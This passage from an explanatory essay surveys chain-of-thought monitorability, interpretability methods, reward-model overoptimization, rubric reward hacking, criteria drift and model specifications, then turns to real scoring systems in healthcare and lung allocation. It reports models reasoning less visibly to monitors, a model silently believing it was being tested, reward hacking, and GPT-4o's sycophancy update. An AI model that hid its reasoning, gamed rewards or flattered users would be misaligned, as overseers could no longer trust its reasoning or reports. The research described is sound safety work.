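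Wang and colleagues found that the first ability improves as a model gets better at predicting text, which they measure by its perplexity. On average, a model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Lowering perplexity is a main goal of the first stage of training, so ordinary progress makes written reasoning less necessary. Some changes to the network's design have the same effect. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), the blogger draganover collects further evidence for the link and asks every leading developer to publish its own figures.

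The second ability can increase when developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, or on text that other models wrote. As recently as March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that 13 reasoning models could rarely control their written reasoning when asked. Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor, but they expect written reasoning to reveal less as models become more intelligent.

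Developers have already seen this in their newest models. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. He adds that OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK AI Security Institute also warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that visible reasoning is becoming less dependable for oversight.

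These findings suggest that the reassuring results from 2025 may not hold for newer models. A task that required written reasoning then may not require it now, so researchers have to repeat the tests for each new model. A model could also keep writing fluent explanations after it no longer needed them to do the task, and a reader would see no difference.

### Reading the model's internal activity

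Another approach is to look for the reasons in the model's activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to translate activations into text using two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first receives activations and writes a description, and the second reconstructs the activations from that description alone. The researchers train the two together to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original.

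The second model would have to guess if a description contained no information about the activations, so training favors informative descriptions. The descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models the researchers tried. Some revealed traits that a model could infer about a user, such as gender or occupation. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its auditors also used the method to find cases in which the model's activations indicated that it believed it was being tested, although it had not written this anywhere.

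This could help a lender who suspects that a model uses an applicant's sex in its decisions. But finding that the model has represented her sex would not prove that it refused her because of it. Like written reasoning, the translations are also fluent text that may be untrue, and the training does not directly reward them for being true or even readable. The second model might reconstruct the numbers well from one accurate phrase in an otherwise wrong description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies by other methods, such as varying the prompt.

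Another tool, the Jacobian lens, identifies individual concepts at intermediate stages of the computation. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output would change if each input changed slightly. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explain in *Circuits Updates* that the lens averages many such tables to estimate which concepts the activations represent. For example, a model asked for the capital of the country where the Nile reaches the sea might represent Egypt before it answers, even if it writes only "Cairo". According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, the lens showed that some of these concepts play a causal role in reasoning that takes several steps, which is stronger evidence than finding that a concept is present.

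Some inputs to the average are very noisy, so Ayonrinde and Lindsey's improved version groups similar activations, calculates a table for each group, and mostly discards the groups that give poor results. It finds intermediate concepts more reliably, but they present it as preliminary.

Neither tool gives a complete account of a decision, and the leading research teams have become less ambitious about producing one. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained that their team at Google DeepMind had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks fully. Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic in December 2026, writing that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team does not yet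 consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

### Training models to report their reasons

Developers could also train models to give more faithful explanations. The simplest approach is to reward a model for acknowledging hints, but this makes acknowledgment a proxy for honesty. Some models in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* reported hints that didn't exist, which shows that a model can acknowledge a hint without being honest. Zaman and Srivastava warn that future training might teach models to mention hints instead of reporting what influenced them.

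When a model is trained to report what influenced its answers, the results are more convincing if it also reports influences that this training did not include. In 2025, Turpin and colleagues found that teaching models to acknowledge cues helped them acknowledge biases they later picked up through reinforcement learning. *CRoS* uses scrambled versions of a model's reasoning to check whether the reasoning affects the answer, rewards the model when it does, and reports gains in accuracy and faithfulness. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* suggests using the altered-case test as a training objective, so that a model learns to give explanations that correctly predict its own behavior.

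All of these methods assume that a model has some access to what influenced it. An October 2025 study listed in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* found evidence that language models can introspect on their internal states. But a model may not use this ability reliably, just as a person who can identify some of their own motives may still misjudge others.

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that doesn't require anyone to know the true reasons in advance. It rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output, measured by mutual information:

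information in the reasoning = uncertainty about the output before reading it − uncertainty after reading it

Suppose a model accepts half of all loan applicants. Before reading its reasoning, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about the decision. If the reasoning lets the observer predict the decision with 90% confidence, about 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning has supplied 0.53 bits. The calculation doesn't involve a monitor, which reduces the risk that the model will learn to write whatever a monitor approves of.

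Bakker and Anwar tried the method on three models whose earlier training had made their reasoning less informative, and monitoring improved for all three. It also helped with models whose reasoning had not been degraded. Monitors became better at predicting unsafe responses, and the reasoning became more relevant to the final answer.

But a model's reasoning can predict its decision without giving the real reason for it. If the model writes "this applicant's debts are too high" whenever it is about to refuse someone, an observer can predict every refusal from that sentence, and the reasoning supplies the full 1 bit. This would be true even if the model were following the branch manager's opinion.

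## Experiments on evaluation functions learned from human judgments

A lender who knows why a model refused an applicant still needs to know whether the model evaluates applicants as the lender would. Developers usually fit a language model's evaluation function to choices people have made rather than writing it by hand, and researchers have measured several ways in which the fitted function departs from what those people want.

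### How a reward model learns from choices

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, describe its steps, which begin with a language model that has already learned to follow instructions:

1. The model writes two replies to each of many prompts.
2. A person chooses the better reply in each pair.
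3. Developers modify a second language model so that it gives each reply a single score, then adjust it until its scores predict the choices. This is the reward model.
4. They train the first model to write replies that score highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behavior.

Step 3 normally relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns two scores into a probability:

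probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Suppose the reward model gives reply A a score of 1.5 and reply B a score of 0.5. The formula then gives a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%, that the person chose A. If the person chose A, training changes the scores only a little. If the person chose B, which the model had given a 27% chance, training changes the scores more, raising B's and lowering A's.

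Only the difference between the scores matters. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same 73%, so no particular score means that a reply is good enough.

### What the choices leave out

Choices can reveal preferences that people have never put into words, and they are easy to collect because nobody has to explain them. In their position paper on human-like reasoning, Keswani and colleagues mention a project that gathered millions of answers to dilemmas about self-driving cars.

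But a choice doesn't show the reason for it. If a loan officer prefers an applicant with a hospital bill to one with a gambling debt, the reason may be how each debt arose, or it may be that the first applicant had a steadier income. The reward model has to infer the reason from other pairs. If few of them involve hospital bills, it may learn nothing about how the officer treats illness.

A comparison also doesn't show whether either option was acceptable. An officer who picks the better of two bad applicants might not want to lend to either.

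The scores also don't show whether officers disagree. If 60% of officers prefer applicant A and 40% prefer B, the best-fitting scores differ by about 0.41. They would differ by the same amount if every officer were slightly unsure and chose A 60% of the time. The lender might want to settle a disagreement among its staff before automating their decisions, but it could not detect one from the scores.

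### Threshold rules and weighted sums

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the US public about who should receive a donated kidney. Each participant compared three pairs of patients and explained their choices. The patient profiles included expected years of life gained, time on the waiting list and number of dependents.

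Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or other rules that a weighted sum, a common way to model such choices, cannot express. Some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Others counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average.

One participant put expected years of life first and looked at dependents only when the years were close. This sounds reasonable, but it can produce choices that no scoring system can match. Suppose "close" means within four years:

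| Patient | Expected years gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 |
| B | 17 | 1 |
| C | 14 | 2 |

A and B are close, so the participant chooses B, who has a dependent. B and C are also close, and the participant chooses C. But A gains six more years than C, so the participant chooses A over C. A reward model would have to score B above A, C above B, and A above C, which is impossible. A larger network would not help, because the difficulty comes from giving each patient a single score. The participant might revise the rule after seeing that it produces this cycle.

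Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built a model that can learn thresholds. It learns a separate rule for each fact about a patient and then combines the results. They fitted it separately to the kidney-allocation choices of each of 55 people and to five simulated decision-makers whose rules they had written. The table compares its accuracy with that of logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum.

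| | First study (15 people) | Second study (40 people) | Simulated decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Learned rules | 90% | 90% | 89% |

For real people, the learned rules and the weighted sum were almost equally accurate, so accuracy alone would give a developer little reason to prefer the learned rules. But the two described people's decisions differently. For one participant, the learned rules showed that going from no dependents to one mattered much more than going from one to two. The weighted sum could not show this, although it was only two percentage points less accurate (76% against 78%).

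A model of the wrong form can do well on ordinary cases and fail on unusual ones. Suppose a person gives a patient 1 point for each expected year and 2 points for having any dependents, while the model gives 1 point for each year and 1 for each dependent. Their scores match for patients with zero or two dependents. But a patient with five dependents and 8 expected years gets 10 points from the person and 13 from the model, while a patient with one dependent and 11 expected years gets 13 from the person and 12 from the model. The person therefore prefers the second patient, while the model ranks the first higher.

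The interviews don't prove that people decide by the rules they describe. When interviewers showed participants five strategies, many said that weighing each factor by its priority best matched their own approach, but they couldn't give precise weights. The true rules are known only for the simulated decision-makers.

### When the score rises and quality falls

A reward model of the right form still makes mistakes, and training another model to score highly on it makes those mistakes more common. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* gives an example with three possible replies: a good one that is 90% acceptable, a mediocre one that is 60% acceptable, and a bad one that is 40% acceptable. The model being trained writes the good and mediocre replies 49% of the time each and the bad one 2% of the time. The reward model ranks the good reply above the mediocre one,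 but it ranks the bad reply highest because of a feature unrelated to quality.

Suppose the machine writes several drafts and keeps the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n sampling.

| Drafts | Chance of keeping the bad reply | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 74% |
| 3 | 6% | 84% |
| 10 | 18% | 81% |
| 100 | 87% | 47% |

The average score rises at every step. Someone who tested the reward model on ordinary replies would think it worked well, since it is wrong about only one in 50. With a hundred drafts, a misjudged reply almost always turns up and gets the highest score.

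Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect at OpenAI. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of people and called its scores "gold". It judged 100,000 pairs of replies, most of which they used to train smaller proxy models. They then optimized language models against the proxies. The proxy scores kept rising while the gold scores rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, the results fit a simple curve:

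gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the outputs have moved from those of the original model. It is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The number α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors offset it. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gold score peaks at a distance of 2 and returns to its starting value at a distance of 4. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using samples of up to 1,000 drafts, then tested its predictions with 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d.

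Larger proxies and more data gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The usual penalty for moving away from the original model had an effect like stopping training early. It did not improve the best gold score at a given distance from that model, although the researchers warned that this might depend on their settings. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) analyzes how the distance at which quality starts to fall depends on the number of human comparisons, a relationship that Gao and colleagues' formula does not state explicitly.

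An imperfect proxy doesn't always produce this curve. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, a reward model that overrates every reply by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so using it does no harm. Gao and colleagues also showed that simple random errors slow the improvement without reversing it. Quality falls only if the errors favor the replies that optimization selects, as in the example with the bad reply.

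A gold reward model is itself a proxy for human judgment, so experiments with known right answers are more convincing. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports one on legal questions. Between the 15th and 45th training steps, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, on a set of 320 questions, the model got 141 wrong that it had previously answered correctly and corrected only four of its earlier mistakes. Its answers were 86 words longer on average and looked more like a lawyer's work, with more citations and legal jargon.

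These experiments add measurements to the theorems about machines that maximize incomplete proxies. In the legal case, the damage was visible within the first tenth of training.

### Standards that change during grading

The people who supply the judgments may also change their minds. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), by Shankar and colleagues, introduced the term "criteria drift" for this after observing nine professionals who build software with language models. A model listed up to three well-known people or things mentioned in each tweet, and the participants marked its outputs good or bad while a tool called EvalGen suggested criteria and wrote automatic checks.

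As the participants graded more outputs, they redefined some criteria and added or dropped others. One who graded before choosing any criteria found rules that were missing from the model's instructions. Another, who had chosen criteria first, said everyone should have to look at 20 examples before choosing any. Several realized they needed to change earlier grades. Without those changes, an evaluation function fitted to all the grades would have mixed two sets of standards.

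At the end, participants rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how well the automatic checks matched their own grades. The ratings ranged from 1 to 6 and averaged 3.8.

The study included only nine people, in sessions of about an hour, and can't show whether they changed their criteria or discovered ones they had always held. The difference matters to the lender assessing applicants with hospital bills, because if it always wanted to forgive such debts, it should also reconsider the applicants it has already refused.

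People revise their standards even without machine output to react to. In the kidney interviews, four of the 20 participants changed an opinion while explaining it. One had said that a patient's working hours shouldn't matter, then used them as a sign of quality of life.

Drift also makes progress hard to measure. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) describes a system that generates research ideas. Its developers tuned it to one set of human ratings and then tested it against a later set, using control ideas as a fixed reference between the two rounds to separate better ideas from changed standards. Suppose the old system's ideas averaged 6.1 in the first round, the new system's averaged 6.0 in the second, and ratings of the control ideas fell by 0.5 between rounds. The fall in control ratings shows that the raters became stricter, so the new ideas would have scored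 about 6.5 by the old standard and are better than the old ones despite their lower average.

*Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) reports that several tools for checking language models require users to state their criteria in advance. It presents Attune, a scoring tool that derives rules from examples instead. The developers found that collecting criteria one at a time is not enough for scoring, because the rules have to work together and cover every case.

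### Further training and new versions

An evaluation function can also change while the principal's criteria stay the same. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o more sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree with users. Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) recount in *SpecEval* that this went against OpenAI's published rules. OpenAI blamed the way it had weighted different feedback signals.

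In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) measured how far training can shift a model's priorities by comparing Meta's Llama 3.1 8B before and after the training that teaches it to follow instructions and behave as its developer wants. For each of eight business decisions, such as how to cut costs, each version ranked five groups by priority 50 times.

| Group ranked first | Before further training | After further training |
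|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | 69% | 28% |
| Customers | 8% | 42% |

Neither version treated the groups equally. The training replaced one set of priorities with another and hardly changed the overall imbalance. A company that used the model to rank its options would adopt those priorities without choosing them, and might adopt different ones with the next version.

When one model grades another, a change in the grader can look like a change in the model it grades. *Who Drifted* (2026) studies how to tell the two apart. One of its tests keeps the same grader but gives it stricter instructions to choose the lower score whenever two scores seem justified. Scores would then fall even if the replies were identical. A company could check for this by having the grader rescore a fixed set of old replies after every update.

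### How far a deploying organization can shift a model

Park also tested whether an organization can use instructions to change a commercial model's recommendations. He calls the range of recommendations the organization can obtain the *behavioural feasible set*. His experiment used 20 decisions, each with two options, one of which fitted the values that developers usually train into their models. In one decision, contamination at a food factory is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can either keep producing and monitor the contamination or stop until it finds the source.

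Each model faced every decision 50 times without added pressure, then 50 times under each of three kinds of pressure: shareholder demands, a financial crisis, and competition. Park counted a reversal when a model that initially favored the developer's values chose the other option more than half the time under pressure.

| Model | Reversals | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama before further training | 20 of 30 | 66.7% |
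| Llama after further training | 5 of 57 | 8.8% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 mini | 15 of 60 | 25.0% |
| Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 of 60 | 1.7% |

A model with a stronger initial preference has to move further to reverse it. If p is its initial probability of choosing the favored option, the smallest shift that brings it to an even split is:

shift needed = ½ × ln(0.5 ÷ p) + ½ × ln(0.5 ÷ (1 − p))

This is 0.51 for a model that chooses the option 90% of the time and 1.61 for one that chooses it 99% of the time. In the decisions that counted for the untrained Llama, it had favored the option only 58% of the time on average, so its high reversal rate partly reflects its weak preference between the options.

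Neither commercial model reversed any recommendation on physical safety or honesty, but on harm to third parties, GPT-5 mini reversed its recommendation in 78% of cases and Claude Haiku in 11%. The choice of supplier can therefore determine which trade-offs an organization can adjust.

Park's conclusion that better prompts cannot solve this problem goes further than his evidence, because he deliberately kept the prompts simple. The crisis prompt said that the company faced bankruptcy without immediate savings, but a real organization could explain its policy at length, with reasons and examples. The experiment shows that brief appeals to pressure seldom change these models' responses. Many principals would welcome that, since a safety adviser whose advice changed at every mention of bankruptcy would be useless. Park's advice to repeat such tests after every update is sound however one reads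 the results.

### Asking people again

The most direct way to fix an outdated reward model is to collect new judgments. Wolf and colleagues repeated the whole training process four times. In each round, they gathered judgments on the latest model's replies to train the reward model on the kinds of reply it now had to score.

Repeating the process over several rounds worked fairly well. In the first round, strong optimization pushed the gold score below its starting level. In the fourth, the score stayed above that level with every tested method of combining judgments from different rounds, and keeping all the judgments worked best. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small gap between proxy and gold scores remained. Starting each round from the original model was safest, because a model that had learned to exploit one reward model often failed to recover under the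 next.

Like Gao and colleagues, Wolf and colleagues used a reward model in place of people, so fatigue and changing standards did not affect the judgments. The experiment therefore shows that new judgments correct a poor description of fixed criteria, but it does not test how well they track criteria that change. With real people, keeping every judgment could preserve standards they no longer hold.

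People can also help by choosing what to check. In an experiment on product descriptions, *Who Validates the Validators?* compared EvalGen, which lets the user edit the criteria, with a fully automatic system. EvalGen caught 73% of the bad descriptions with four checks, and the automatic system caught 49% with nine. Each also rejected 39% of the good ones. On summaries of medical calls, the two systems did equally well.

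### Rubrics

Developers can also write the criteria down. A rubric is a list of criteria for a particular prompt, each with a weight, and a language model checks whether a reply meets them. Suppose a question about a medicine has these criteria:

- names the main side effect (5 points)
- says when to see a doctor (3 points)
- gives the correct dose (2 points)

A reply that meets the first and last criteria scores 7 out of 10. Adding a sentence about seeing a doctor raises the score to 10, even if the model also adds three rambling paragraphs and a false claim about alcohol, because the rubric covers neither.

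Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and science questions using rubrics. They compared the judge used in training with a panel of three stronger models. Every 25 training steps, they measured the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that all three panel models rejected. With a weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%.

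The weak and strong judges made the same kinds of mistake. They gave full credit for meeting part of a criterion, credited claims the reply only implied, or accepted a reply on roughly the right topic.

A better judge could not correct flaws in the rubrics. After a model was trained on medical questions with the strong judge, the panel preferred its reply to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric. Without the rubric, the panel preferred the original model's reply on 78.4% of prompts. The panel's ratings on a 1-to-7 scale show that the trained model improved in some respects and got worse in others.

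| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded replies for including something, and less than 9% concerned errors or unwanted content. This is probably because it is easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way it could go wrong. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by changing the balance. Another limitation is that the panel consisted of language models. Language models misjudged which explanations would teach people in the circuit experiment, so doctors might have rated the replies differently.

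Others have tried to make rubrics harder to exploit. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), one method drops some criteria at random at each training step, so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* itself looks for faults in rubrics and repairs them before training starts. Both methods could help with a rubric that rewards padding, but not with one whose writers have since changed their minds.

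### Published specifications

Some developers publish general rules for their models' behavior. SpecEval tested whether 16 models from six developers follow such rules. A language model wrote 20 test prompts for each rule, another model answered them, and a third judged whether each answer complied. In the main comparison, each developer's own model both answered the prompts and judged the answers.

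| Developer | Rules tested | Share of answers judged to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49 | 81.6% |
| OpenAI | 46 | 75.9% |
| Google | 23 | 64.0% |

A developer's model ought to satisfy the developer's rules by its own judgment, so these gaps are a failing. But Ahmed and colleagues deliberately included difficult prompts, so the gaps don't show that the models broke the rules in a fifth or more of ordinary conversations. Google's rules were written in 2022 for an earlier system, Sparrow, which may partly explain Google's low score. All the models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

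Some of the apparent failures came from faults in the rules. Under one OpenAI rule, models were to try to prevent imminent harm but give only generic advice, with a disclaimer about their lack of expertise. In one test, several models explained how to perform CPR. The judges marked them down for breaking the rule, although CPR could have saved the person's life. A model trained on those verdicts would learn to offer a disclaimer instead of CPR instructions.

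### OpenAI's revised Model Spec

OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec, its published rules, on October 29, 2026, and explained the changes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The document now has five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness comes first. Models should serve what people value, within limits OpenAI sets and under human oversight, and should normally treat a person's instructions as the best evidence of what that person values. OpenAI also removed much of its detailed guidance on style.

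Its stated reason is that more capable models will need judgment to handle situations their instructions don't cover. It is therefore exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter as well as what they require.

The CPR case supports this reasoning, since a model that understood the rule's purpose would handle it easily. But the revision also makes compliance harder to check. Under an earlier version of the Spec, refusals were supposed to be one sentence long, which anyone can verify, whereas reasonable people might disagree about whether a refusal showed care.

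The advantage of this kind of revision over retraining a reward model is that anyone can compare the old text with the new. Users can see which criteria OpenAI has changed and object to the changes, though the text doesn't show how far the models' behavior has shifted to match.

### Rules and learned judgment

Whether written rules are easier to inspect than a reward model depends on what applies them. A loan applicant can read the rule behind the loan score and do the arithmetic. People can also read the criteria in a rubric, but a language model decides whether a reply meets them.

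*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested whether such a judge uses the criteria it is given. In 1,000 medical conversations, the researchers reversed the meaning of the rubric but left the reply unchanged, which should have reversed the verdict. The verdict reversed for only 16.8% of replies written by the Gemma model and 32.2% of those written by Llama. Another language model wrote the reversed rubrics, and some may have been faulty, but that is unlikely to explain most of the failures. The judge seems to have relied largely on its own standard for a good reply.

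Audits of this kind work like the altered-case test of a model's explanations and need no access to the model's internals. Another method is to plant known faults in a judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with biases, studies how models learn to exploit them, and presents an automated detector for such exploitation, though a detector that finds planted biases may still miss one that nobody has thought of.

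An audit score can become a proxy as well. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* reports an experiment by Wahi on a system that looked for defects and explained its findings. Changing the system's prompt raised agreement between its explanations and the reference explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system had copied the references' vocabulary and its defect findings had become no more precise.

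The lender is better off with a written rule to disregard debts caused by illness as long as the cases resemble those the lender had in mind. Staff can read the rule, applicants can appeal to it, and it stays the same until somebody changes it. But it doesn't settle whether to disregard the debt of someone who borrowed money to stay at home with a sick child. A reward model trained on loan officers' choices will score every such applicant and may well treat the debt as the officers would, but the lender can find out only by testing the model.

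The lender could give the model pairs of files that differ only in the cause of the debt, and ask officers to judge the same pairs without seeing the model's scores. If the officers forgive the parent's debt and the model doesn't, the lender can add the case to the rule or to the training data. It would need to repeat the test with new pairs after each update, and include some old pairs to check whether the officers have changed their minds.

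## Scoring systems in public use and how they were corrected

Testing a model on paired files helps only if somebody runs the test and somebody has the power to act on the result. Hospitals, a transplant network and courts have used scores to make decisions about people. In a few cases, the record shows how people found a fault, who could correct it and what they did.

### Predicting cost instead of need

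Many US health systems run programs that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The programs are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product.

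The health systems wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, assuming these patients would benefit most. But the software predicted how much each patient would cost in the coming year. It used data from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not race. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3% for the program. Doctors received information about patients above the 55th percentile and considered whether to enroll them.

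Cost is a reasonable proxy because sicker people usually need more care. The predictions were also about equally accurate for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues could look beyond cost because they also had the patients' diagnoses and laboratory results. At the score that triggered automatic identification, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Among patients with the same number of illnesses, Black patients' care cost about $1,800 less a year, which the researchers attribute to unequal access to care and to how the health system treats Black patients. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a White patient to get the same score.

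Leaving race out of the inputs could not prevent this, because the bias came from the choice of cost as the target. Reading the model's weights would probably not have exposed it either, since every weight could have been right for predicting cost. The target was not secret, since the Society of Actuaries had compared ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. An algorithm could do well in that comparison and still misjudge who was sick.

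### Changing the target

The researchers then trained three new models on the same data, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| What the model predicted | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
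| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients in the group and reduced the group's share of the total cost. A hospital that ran the program mainly to save money might have preferred the model that predicted cost, so a hospital would have to decide on its own criteria before choosing what to predict.

The paper's abstract gives a larger figure, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5%, from a different calculation. The researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until patients at the margin were equally healthy. The increase shows the size of the disparity, but no retrained model achieved it.

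Doctors did little to correct the score, although they had the final say on many patients. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. If patients had been picked at random within each band of scores, at that band's actual enrollment rate, the share would have been 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health from each band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

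Only the manufacturer could change the product, and the researchers contacted it after finishing their analysis. The company repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried a new target that combined health and cost, with the same inputs and training process, and the excess fell by 84% to 7,758. They planned to include the improvement in a later version, so the 84% reduction was measured in a test on the company's data, not in hospitals using the new score.

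### A published score for donated lungs

The software company decided for itself what its score should predict. By contrast, the weights used to rank Americans waiting for a lung transplant are public, and a committee and a board debate them. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets these weights under the oversight of the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), a federal agency.

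Since March 9, 2023, the network has ranked candidates by a composite score, which it calculates separately for each candidate and each organ offer. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* gives the weights before and after a recent revision:

| Part of the score | Earlier weight | Revised weight |
|---|---|---|
| Expected survival over one year on the waiting list | 25 | 23.61 |
| Expected survival over five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
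| Biology that makes a match harder to find (blood type, immune sensitivity, height) | 15 | 14.17 |
| Patient access (candidates under 18 and people who once donated an organ) | 25 | 23.61 |
| Placement efficiency (distance to the donor hospital) | 10 | 15 |

A rating scale determines how many of the available points a candidate gets for each part of the score. The network can therefore change either how much blood type counts or how many points each blood type earns. Its Lung Transplantation Committee studies simulations of different weights and scales and makes recommendations, which the network's board votes on. Simulations can estimate how many people would die under each set of weights, but they cannot determine how much priority a child should have over an adult.

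### Blood type O

Candidates with blood type O can normally receive lungs only from type O donors, but type O lungs are compatible with every blood type. Type O candidates therefore compete with everyone else for the only lungs they can use. The score gave them extra points for this, but not enough. On September 27, 2023, less than seven months after the launch, the network changed the rating scale for blood type.

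According to OPTN's *18-month monitoring report available for lung continuous distribution policy*, transplant rates for type O candidates rose after the change. The overall death rate on the waiting list had fallen since the launch, and survival six months after a transplant was the same as before.

The correction was incomplete. At a meeting in October 2025, summarized by OPTN (2025), the committee compared the two years after the change with the two years before the launch. Candidates of every blood type were getting transplants at a higher rate, and significantly fewer type O candidates were dying on the waiting list. But transplant rates had risen more for the other blood types, widening the gap. The review *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* similarly finds better access for women and short candidates but a continuing disparity for type O.

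Whether the score was still unfair to type O candidates depended on the measure. The proportion of candidates who eventually got a transplant differed little between blood types, but the gap in transplant rates had widened. One committee member asked which weight would work best for the proportion, the rate and the waiting time together. The presenter replied that they could consider how to combine the three measures, which would mean deciding how much each matters.

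The committee looked at simulations in which the weight on blood type ranged from 0% to 50%. Increasing the weight narrowed the gap but didn't close it, while total deaths on the waiting list and travel distances stayed about the same. Changing the rating scale alone would have achieved little, because type O candidates already had the maximum points for blood type. Based on these simulations, the committee decided to propose a new approach to blood type.

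### A revision the committee did not want

HRSA was also worried that the organizations that recover donated lungs sometimes skipped candidates and offered the lungs to people lower on the list. This happened with about 15% of lungs in 2024, an increase that HRSA officials linked to the new score, under which lungs traveled farther and more hospitals had to respond to offers. Some committee members thought other causes also mattered, including families' time limits and hospitals that declined an organ at the last minute.

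When organizations skip candidates on the official list, the published score no longer determines who gets the organ. Among type O lung donors, 87% had type O recipients when organizations followed the official order, compared with 78% when they skipped candidates. Correcting only the formula would leave this part of type O candidates' disadvantage in place.

The board asked for changes that would reduce the problem, and the committee considered giving more weight to placement efficiency. In November 2025, 12 members voted to keep the weight unchanged and continue monitoring (OPTN, 2025). Out-of-order allocation had been falling without any change to the score, and simulations suggested that increasing the weight would slightly lower transplant rates for children and short candidates. The committee also had to name a fallback in case the board insisted on a change. Nine members chose a weight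 of 15% with a new distance scale, and three abstained.

Three days later, the board voted 30 to 2 to raise the weight to 15% as an emergency measure, as the meeting summary from OPTN (2025) records. The other parts of the score had to shrink from 90 points to 85. Suppose two candidates are waiting for the same lung, one at a hospital near the donor and the other farther away but more urgently ill:

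| | Nearby candidate | More urgent candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier weights: placement efficiency | 10 | 6 |
| Earlier weights: everything else | 23 | 28 |
| Earlier total | 33 | 34 |
| Revised weights: placement efficiency | 15 | 9 |
| Revised weights: everything else | 21.7 | 26.4 |
| Revised total | 36.7 | 35.4 |

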